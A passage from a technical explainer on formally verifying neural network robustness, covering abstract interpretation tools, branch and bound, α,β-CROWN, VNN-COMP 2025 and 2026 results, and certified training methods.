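So the zonotope domain was precise enough for this property, and the weakness was in the transformer. DeepZ also avoids the merge, which makes it faster. On a network with 610 hidden neurons, Singh, Gehr and colleagues found that AI² was much slower than DeepZ and proved fewer properties. DeepZ proved as many as Fast-Lin, a tool based on linear bounds, and was up to 2.5 times as fast.

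The table gives DeepZ's results on larger networks for the first 100 test images of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Here ε is the greatest change to any pixel, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness.

| Images | Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
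| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The proof rate depends much more on ε than on the number of neurons. For the digits, an ε of 0.1 allows each pixel to change by up to a tenth of the full range. For the photographs, an ε of 0.006 allows a change of only about one and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, yet DeepZ proved only half of the properties. The unproved half may include both images that a small change would make the network misclassify and images that are robust, so 50% is a lower limit on the share that are robust. All the networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, which makes networks easier to certify, so the figures don't apply to ordinarily trained networks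 of the same size.

### Completing an analysis and proving something with it

DeepZ and DeepPoly became part of ERAN (ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks), an open-source analyser from the SRI Lab in Zurich. Later work focused on making these methods fast enough for larger networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent advance, Scepter, which runs DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons. In the paper's tests, the largest network that any earlier implementation of DeepPoly could complete had about 968,000 neurons.

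Scepter separates the numbers in an analysis from their arrangement. Suppose a network has two convolutional layers with a ReLU between them, and each neuron in those layers reads three neighbouring values. Back-substitution first expresses each output in terms of three neurons in the middle, then in terms of five inputs. All the other coefficients are zero. The values of the nonzero coefficients depend on the weights and the input region, but their positions depend only on how the network's layers connect.

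Earlier tools recompute these positions in every analysis. The graphics processor, which multiplies the coefficients, often has to wait while the main processor works out which ones to multiply next. Scepter does this work once for a given network and generates a program that contains only the arithmetic. Anyone can then reuse the program for other images, or for the same network with different weights. On networks that both tools finished analyzing, Scepter's version of DeepPoly was on average 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for computing linear bounds.

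The next table shows how long Scepter takes for one image on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. ResNet18 and ResNet50 are deep image classifiers with connections that skip layers.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvBig (MNIST) | 48,064 | 0.2 | 0.0005 s | 0.0007 s | 0.017 s | 0.012 s |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 558,080 | 0.001 | 0.08 s | 0.09 s | 21 s | 8 s |
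| ResNet50 (CIFAR-10) | 2.94 million | 0.00004 | 0.13 s | 0.16 s | Not completed | 190 s |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 13.6 million | 0.000075 | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | Not completed | 909 s |

On VGG-16, DeepPoly takes about 380 times as long as interval analysis. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what the tighter bounds can prove. Running time doesn't measure this, because an analysis can finish with bounds too wide to rule out any class. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" of the largest networks, but they report running times for these networks, not the share of images proved robust.

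The values of ε for these two networks are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is 52 times the ε for VGG-16 and 98 times the ε for ResNet50. So even a complete set of proofs at these distances wouldn't cover changing a single pixel by one brightness step. DeepZ's 2018 results on digits allowed changes over a thousand times as large as those for VGG-16, but on networks with less than a hundredth as many neurons.

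Scepter's developers proved that, apart from rounding, it computes the same bounds as the general version of each analysis. A slower implementation with enough time and memory could therefore prove anything Scepter proves in one pass. But Scepter's speed helps when the analyser gets tighter bounds by dividing the input region into many smaller ones and analysing each separately.

They tested this on 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. With Scepter computing the DeepPoly bounds, the procedure settled each property within 19 seconds, typically processing over 6 million regions per second. With auto_LiRPA, it settled only 12 within 25 seconds, and Scepter proved the other 68.

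The difference was much smaller on a second set of 36 problems, which concern safety certificates for nine control systems. Within the limit of 100 seconds, Scepter proved 15 properties and auto_LiRPA proved 14, and both found counterexamples to 18. Scepter was 3.4 times as fast on the problems that both solved.

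## Tightening bounds that are too loose

The linear bounds for y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) give y ≤ 3, so they can't prove the true claim y ≤ 2.5. A verifier can divide the problem into cases or describe the ReLUs more precisely, and the leading tools do both.

### Splitting into cases

As before, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ are the inputs of the two ReLUs, p and q are their outputs, and x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. If a ≤ 0, then p = 0 and y = q, which is at most 2. If a ≥ 0, then p = a, but the upper line for q still gives only

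y ≤ a + ½b + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

Splitting this second case on the sign of b settles it, and the three resulting cases prove y ≤ 2:

| Case | Value of y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | q | 2 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | a = x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | a + b = 2x₁ | 2 |

*Branch and bound* automates this. It computes a bound for each case, drops the case if the bound proves the claim, and otherwise splits it again. It stops when no cases remain or when it finds a counterexample. A neuron is *unstable* if its input can be either negative or positive. Once the splits fix the sign of every unstable neuron's input, the network is affine within that case and a linear program can decide it exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but m unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵐ cases.

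A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting x₁ at 0, and then cutting x₂ at 0 where x₁ is positive, gives three boxes with upper bounds of 4/3, 2.5 and 2.5, which are just enough to prove the claim. But no number of boxes will prove y ≤ 2 with these bounds, because a box that contains the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1 always has points on both sides of b = 0.

Input splitting tends to work better with few inputs. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, while halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph gives 2³⁰⁷². Splitting an input narrows neuron ranges in every layer and works with any activation function. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

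Sometimes a verifier can shrink a region without splitting it. The first bound in the example was y ≤ x₁ + 2, so a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 would need x₁ > 0.5. If the verifier keeps only that part of the region, a and b both lie in [−0.5, 2], and the new upper lines give

y ≤ 0.8(a + 0.5) + 0.8(b + 0.5) = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves the claim without any split. The developers of α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, added a technique of this kind called Clip-and-Verify. They report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that it can more than halve the running time for verifying the stability of neural controllers.

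### Optimising the slopes

The lower line αv for an unstable ReLU is sound for every slope α between 0 and 1, but DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1 regardless of the property to be proved. *α-CROWN*, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues published in 2021, adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible.

Suppose the goal is a lower bound on p − ½a. This quantity equals ½|a|, so it is never negative. Replacing p with αa gives (α − ½)a, and since a lies in [−2, 2], the bound is

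−2|α − ½|.

Both of DeepPoly's choices give −1, but α = ½ gives the exact answer, 0. Nobody can find the best slopes by hand in a large network, so α-CROWN starts from initial slopes and improves them by gradient ascent, which works like the gradient descent used to train networks. It can stop after any step because every slope it tries gives a sound bound.

In a deep network, α-CROWN also optimises the bounds on hidden neurons, and the narrower ranges improve the upper lines in later layers too. It can use different slopes for each neuron or output it bounds, since slopes that work well for one bound may work poorly for another. Every step recomputes the bounds and their gradient, so 20 steps take at least 20 times as long as computing the bounds once.

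Optimising the slopes doesn't help with y ≤ 2.5. Only the upper lines enter that bound, and they have no free slope.

### Using the split constraints

After a split, the verifier should replace the ReLU with its linear piece and also use the fact that only part of the input region belongs to the case. In the case a ≥ 0, for example, y is at least a = x₁ + x₂. Minimising x₁ + x₂ over the whole box gives a lower bound of −2, although a is never negative in this case.

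*β-CROWN*, by Shiqi Wang and colleagues (2021), includes the constraint by means of a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since βa is not negative in this case, subtracting it from a lower bound leaves a lower bound:

y ≥ a − βa = (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂) ≥ −2|1 − β|.

With β = 1 the bound becomes 0, which is exact. For a case with a ≤ 0, the method adds βa instead. Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so β-CROWN can optimise the multipliers together with the slopes and stop at any time.

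The multipliers can also expose a case that contains no inputs at all. Suppose a larger network has a third neuron with input x₁ − ½, and consider the case a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 and x₁ − ½ ≥ 0. The first two constraints imply x₁ ≤ 0, which contradicts the third. Using the multipliers β, β and 2β adds

βa + βb − 2β(x₁ − ½) = β

to any lower bound. The verifier can make β as large as it likes, so it can prove anything about this case and close it.

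Each split adds only one number to optimise, and back-substitution accounts for the constraint by changing one coefficient. A graphics processor can therefore bound many cases at once. Earlier complete verifiers often solved a separate linear program for each case, which was much slower.

### Cutting off impossible combinations

The tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU is the triangle bounded by 0, v and the upper line. Using this triangle for both neurons still gives y ≤ 3, because it allows p = q = 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

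A *cutting plane* is an extra inequality that removes such points without removing any real run. In this example, p + q ≤ 2 is one. GCP-CROWN (2022) accepts cuts that involve any of the network's neurons and gives each cut its own multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits. It can take the cuts from a general *mixed-integer programming* solver, which represents each unstable neuron by a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise.

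Cuts can also come from earlier cases. Suppose branch and bound has proved the claim whenever neurons 3 and 8 are active and neuron 5 is inactive. Then every counterexample must satisfy

z₃ + z₈ + (1 − z₅) ≤ 2.

This inequality can be false for ordinary runs, but the verifier can use it because it is searching only for counterexamples. BICCOS (2024), which is also part of α,β-CROWN, tries to drop some of the splits from a settled case. If the proof didn't depend on neuron 5, the stronger cut z₃ + z₈ ≤ 1 rules out twice as many activation patterns. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a similar idea from solvers for logical formulas, which learn a new clause from each contradiction. Cuts take time to find and add multipliers to optimise, so they are worthwhile only if they eliminate enough cases.

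### Relaxing several neurons together

PRIMA, which Mark Müller and colleagues published in 2022, derives joint constraints for small groups of neurons. For a group of two, it first bounds the inputs, their sum and their difference. In the example a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2, and the possible pairs (a, b) form a diamond. The two axes divide the diamond into four triangles, and in each triangle both ReLUs are linear. It is therefore enough to look at the corners:

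| (a, b) | (p, q) | p + q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The smallest convex set that contains these five points satisfies p + q ≤ 2, so the joint relaxation gives the exact maximum without splitting. With only the separate ranges of a and b, and no bound on a + b, the relaxation would have to allow a = b = 2, and the bound on p + q would be 4.

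A group of k neurons can have 2ᵏ pieces, and a layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 166 million groups of three. PRIMA therefore chooses a limited number of overlapping groups and approximates the convex hull of each group's pieces. It then solves a linear program with all the resulting constraints, which takes much longer than back-substitution.

*Semidefinite relaxations*, which Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang applied to ReLU networks in 2018, relate neurons through products. The statement p = ReLU(a) is equivalent to p ≥ 0, p ≥ a and p² = pa. Adding the last equation to its counterpart for q and rearranging gives

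(y − x₁)² + (p − q − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

So y is at most x₁ + √2, which is at most 2.42, and this proves the claim. A semidefinite program can find arguments of this kind automatically. It treats every product of two variables as an unknown in a large matrix and requires the matrix to be *positive semidefinite*, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the variables, computed from the matrix entries, is non-negative. The actual products always satisfy this condition, so the relaxation is sound. But a network with 1,000 inputs and neurons needs a matrix with about a million entries, and the solving time grows much faster than the matrix size. None of the tool descriptions in the 2026 competition report mentions semidefinite relaxations.

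### What no relaxation can avoid

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. One can see why it is hard by translating a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

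outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so it also needs ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Some input makes all these quantities zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

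This result concerns the worst case. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues showed that many incomplete verifiers, including those based on linear bounds, relax each neuron separately, and that a linear program gives the best bound such methods can reach. They solved this program exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but this hardly narrowed the gap between the largest input changes that verifiers could prove harmless and the smallest that attacks could exploit. They called this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*. Much of the later progress came from other methods, such as branch and bound, cuts and joint relaxations of several neurons.

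Later theorems explain why it is hard to avoid the barrier by redesigning the network. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for some simple functions of several inputs, single-neuron relaxations can't exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes them. The maximum of two inputs is one such function. If a network computes it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between 0 and 1, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

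Joint relaxations have a limit of their own. Consider a first layer that computes p = ReLU(x) and n = ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and a second layer that computes

p + n − ReLU(p − n) − ReLU(n − p).

The result is always 0, because p and n are never both positive. But the possible pairs (p, n) include (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any convex description of them also includes the midpoint (½, ½), where the result is 1. Even a perfect joint relaxation of the first layer therefore can't prove that the result is 0 if the analyser passes only its convex description to the second. Relaxing both layers together would give exact bounds in this example, but Yuhao Mao, Yani Zhang and Martin Vechev proved that for any fixed number of layers relaxed together, the bounds are inexact for some deeper network. They also proved that dividing the input region into suitable pieces makes the bounds exact again,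 and in this example splitting x at 0 is enough.

### Reusing earlier proofs

Some properties require very many related proofs. To show that changing any three pixels of an image never alters its class, a verifier may have to consider many sets of pixels. *Proof sharing* saves a box of neuron values at some hidden layer, called a *template*, after proving that every state in it leads to the right class. If all the states reachable in a later proof lie inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

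Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when this saves time. If each of L layers takes equally long, the speedup from a template at layer k is

1 / (1 + c − ρ(L − k)/L),

where ρ is the share of queries that fit the template and c is the cost of making and checking templates, as a share of the original running time. For instance, with seven layers, a template at layer 2, c = 0.05 and ρ = 0.8, the analysis runs about 2.1 times as fast. If no query fits, it runs about 5% slower.

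A template must treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any query the template covers. If different queries make different neurons unstable, a template that covers them all has so many unstable neurons that the verifier probably can't prove anything about it. Das and colleagues found that this happens often in early layers, and that networks trained to be easy to verify generally have higher match rates.

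They tested an existing policy that always puts templates at layers 2 and 3, using 750,000 queries per network. In one set of tests, the policy made verification up to 1.91 times as fast when enough queries matched, and up to 14% slower when few or none did. Their own tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample queries per image and then chooses the layers and templates, or uses none. On one digit classifier, FastCert raised the match rate from 0.5% to 88.7% and turned a 9% slowdown into a 1.17-fold speedup. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. These tests used single-pass analyses with zonotopes and intervals, so the gain for branch and bound may differ.

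### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance. An *instance* is one property of one network, and a verifier solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The main track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 instances in 2025, and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in 2026. The table shows the main results.

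| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Wrong, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95%) | 0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Did not enter | – | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 (78%) | 0 or 2 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 (90%) | 5 or 17 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| SuperSimple | Did not enter | – | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

The second figure for wrong answers in 2025 applies if the organisers allow for tiny rounding differences when they check counterexamples. The percentages for the two years aren't directly comparable, because the main track gained several harder benchmarks in 2026. The percentages also depend heavily on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 instances on small sentence classifiers. Without it, α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the 2026 instances and PyRAT 71%.

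SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Part of the difference in proofs arises because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the instances that plain CROWN can prove. On the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

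Vibecheck combines zonotopes, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Its developers created it with Claude Code in two months, and it came second in its first year.

The next table compares the top three tools of 2026 on selected benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability (LSNC) | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
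| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 |
| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 |
| VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

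The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its 18 properties allow changes to only one pixel. PyRAT matched α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu and several other benchmarks with few inputs, yet it proved none of the stability properties of the smallest network. On the larger image classifiers, it solved about two thirds as many instances as α,β-CROWN, or slightly more. PyRAT's developers used a CPU-only machine in 2025 and one with a GPU in 2026, and PyRAT's score on a benchmark of networks for computer systems rose from 40 to 163 out of 194.

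### Wrong answers

The competition counts missing and invalid counterexamples as wrong answers, along with false proofs. In 2026 the new tool Agate had 955 wrong answers, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. False proofs matter more for safety. The 2025 competition included 50 instances with hidden counterexamples. With the small tolerance for rounding, NeuralSAT wrongly declared 12 of these properties proved, and another verifier, CORA, wrongly declared 18 proved.

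SobolBox is a tool that infers safety from samples. It looks for the network's extreme outputs by sampling and local search, and reports a property as proved if the property permits the extremes it finds. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". With the same tolerance, SobolBox gave 403 wrong answers on safeNLP in 2025.

A tool with no recorded errors may still be unsound, because the organisers can identify a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed the instances where they found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its result on transformers needs independent confirmation.

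### What remains unsolved

α,β-CROWN left 208 instances undecided in 2026, and 200 of them concern image classifiers. These have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so splitting the input region is rarely practical, and they can have a great many unstable neurons.

The vision transformers account for 77 of the undecided instances, although they have only two or three layers and each pixel may change by only one brightness step. Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are often loose. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons output only −1 or 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them and left the other nine undecided. The output of such a neuron jumps between −1 and 1 at zero, so a convex relaxation has to include all the values in between.

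Even networks trained to be easy to verify can be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It failed to decide 2,994 of the 60,000 properties. Two of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 to withstand changes of up to two brightness steps and differed only in width. The verifier ran out of time on 658 properties of the narrower one and 1,433 of the wider one.

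## Training networks that can be certified

Whether a verifier succeeds depends on the network as well as the method. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the network classifies its training examples correctly, but it does nothing to keep the verifier's bounds narrow. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) reports that verifiers of ordinary networks therefore either take a long time or produce trivial bounds.

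*Adversarial training*, which searches for a damaging change to each training image and then trains on the changed image, doesn't solve this. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255, or two brightness steps per pixel. The network classified 72% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks. But the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

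The bounds depend on how a network computes a function, as well as on the function itself. For example, the expressions

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

are both 1 up to x = 0, fall in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stay there. For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for the upper expression and the exact range, [0, 1], for the lower one. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give a similar pair. Training can therefore look for weights that classify about as well but have tighter bounds.

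### Putting the bound into the loss

Training minimises a *loss*, a number that is large when the network's answer is poor. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the score of the true class minus the score of the other class. *Certified training* replaces m with the lowest margin the bounds allow over the input region.

Suppose the bounds put the true class's score in [1.0, 3.0] and its rival's in [0.5, 1.5]. The worst-case margin is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which gives a loss of ln(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.97. At the midpoints, the margin is 1.0 and the loss is about 0.31. As the margin increases, the loss falls at a rate of 0.62 per unit at the worst case, compared with 0.27 at the midpoints, so using the worst case gives this example more influence on the next training step.

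The worst-case margin equals the difference between the midpoints minus the two radii, here 1.0 − (1.0 + 0.5) = −0.5. Training can raise it by increasing the difference or shrinking the radii. If training halves both radii and leaves the midpoints alone, the loss falls to about 0.58 and the margin becomes 0.25, which proves robustness for this example because it is positive. In general, any loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 proves robustness for the example it is computed on.

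An affine layer multiplies the radii by the absolute values of its weights, so the certified loss pushes the weights towards zero. Smaller weights also make the network less responsive to real differences between images, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev introduced this kind of training in 2018 with DiffAI, short for "differentiable abstract interpretation". Its abstract transformers are formulas in the weights, so the usual software can compute their gradients. In the same year, Sven Gowal and colleagues trained networks with plain interval arithmetic, which they called *interval bound propagation*, or IBP. The intervals are so wide at first that the certified loss makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ε = 0 and the ordinary loss, and moved gradually to the full ε and the certified loss over hundreds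 of passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 49.49% of the unaltered images correctly, and they proved that it classifies 32.04% of all the images correctly under every change of up to 8/255.

### Bounding less of the region

Intervals computed over the whole region usually overstate the worst case, so training with them shrinks the weights more than robustness requires. SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues published in 2023, uses an attack to find a damaging point and then computes intervals only for a small box around it. TAPS, from the same year, trains the first part of the network with intervals and the rest with attacks.

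MTL-IBP, by Alessandro De Palma and colleagues (2024), uses a weighted average of two losses:

α × certified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss.

In the example above, suppose an attack finds an input with a margin of 0.4. The adversarial loss is then about 0.51, and with α = 0.01 the average is about 0.52. The training loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it no longer proves anything. The final certificate is still sound because a sound verifier, usually one that uses branch and bound, checks the finished network.

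The weight α is usually small. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. Lowering α raised standard accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once α was too small to keep the bounds tight.

Their own method, AD-CERT, keeps the certified loss but changes the adversarial part. It trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a second network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the unaltered ones. The ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas AD-CERT has a finite target. For example, if the teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and a rival 0.1, the target margin is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. CC-DIST, another method by De Palma, also uses a teacher but trains the second network to copy the teacher's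 internal features.

### How accurate the networks are

*Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. The table gives both for CIFAR-10, in per cent. The "retuned" rows come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), which used an automated search for better training settings. Melis and colleagues compiled or measured the figures in the other rows, and those for 2025 come from the CTBench benchmark.

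| Method | Year of result | Standard, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2025 | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| IBP, retuned | 2026 | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| SABR, retuned | 2026 | 80.15 | 64.44 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 2025 | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 2026 | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
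| CC-DIST | 2026 | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 2022 | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks at both sizes, but it leads CC-DIST by less than half a percentage point. Kaulen and colleagues found that retraining the same network with different random numbers can shift the results by about that much, so the order of the top methods is uncertain. On TinyImageNet, with changes of up to 1/255, their retuned MTL-IBP reached 30.67%, well above AD-CERT's 28.19%.

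For changes of 2/255, the newer methods beat IBP by about 9 points. At 8/255 there has been little progress. The best certified accuracy for ReLU networks rose from 32.04% in 2018 to 35.84% in 2026, and IBP with good settings now comes within half a point of that. SortNet does much better at this size, but it isn't a ReLU network. Its design guarantees that changing every pixel by at most ε changes each score by at most ε, so a prediction is certified without further analysis if its score leads every other score by more than 2ε.

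All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings using results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images instead, the trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy were almost always worse.

### Why looser bounds train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that intervals work better for training than DeepZ and DeepPoly, even though those two usually prove more about a finished network. They trained the same digit classifier with five kinds of bounds and certified each resulting network at ε = 0.3 with the bounds used to train it. To measure the tightness of each kind of bound, they plotted the share of images certified at each ε on an ordinarily trained network and took the area under the curve.

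| Bounds | Tightness | Continuous in the weights | Sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% |

hBox treats affine layers exactly, as zonotopes do, but uses intervals for ReLUs whose input can change sign. It is never looser than plain intervals. With a perfect training procedure it could therefore never do worse, because it certifies every image that intervals certify at the best weights for intervals. Since it does worse in practice, the problem must lie in finding good weights.

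One cause is that the bounds can be discontinuous in the weights. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where w is a weight to be trained. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is always 1, and interval analysis computes it exactly. DeepPoly also gives 1 while w ≤ 0. Once w is positive, it switches to its other lower line and its bound becomes w, so the bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes 0. Training follows the slope of the loss, but the slope on either side of the jump does not reflect it.

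The other cause is what Jovanović and colleagues call *sensitivity*. They shift the first layer's weights by an amount t and examine how the final bounds change. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in t. DeepZ's slope for a ReLU, however, is u/(u − l), where both u and l depend on t, and later layers add and multiply many such fractions. For a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons and ReLUs between them, the result can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

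These explanations fit the table, but five kinds of bounds are too few to separate the causes. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the unfavourable properties one at a time. Fixing one often made another worse, and none of the modified bounds did better than intervals.

Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). They kept the tight bounds and smoothed the loss, replacing the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. In the example with the jump, this turns the drop at w = 0 into a continuous slope that passes through about 0.5. They proved that smoothing makes the loss continuous and reduces the sharpness of local optima.

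In one comparison, smoothing raised the certified accuracy of DeepPoly training from 90.04% to 91.88%. IBP reached 91.23% without smoothing and 90.46% with it. With smoothing, then, the tightest bounds were the best for training, which is good evidence that the shape of the loss causes the paradox. But the gain over IBP without smoothing is small, and the amount of smoothing has to be tuned, because too little leaves the bad optima in place and too much makes the loss almost flat. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes IBP as the method of choice for training, with tighter bounds used only for verification afterwards.

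### What interval-certified networks can and cannot compute

The low certified accuracies raise the question of whether intervals are simply too imprecise for the task. Baader and colleagues proved that in one sense they are not. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in the region, the interval I that interval analysis computes for the network satisfies

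[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ I ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on B.

The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2 and builds a small network for each, whose computed interval is never taller than the slice. For any box, at most four slices add an error, two at the bottom of the range and two at the top, so each bound is off by at most δ. Since f can itself be a trained network, every accurate and robust network has a near-copy that interval analysis can prove robust, though the theorem doesn't limit the copy's size. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extends the result to other activation functions and shows that there is no efficient general way to construct such networks.

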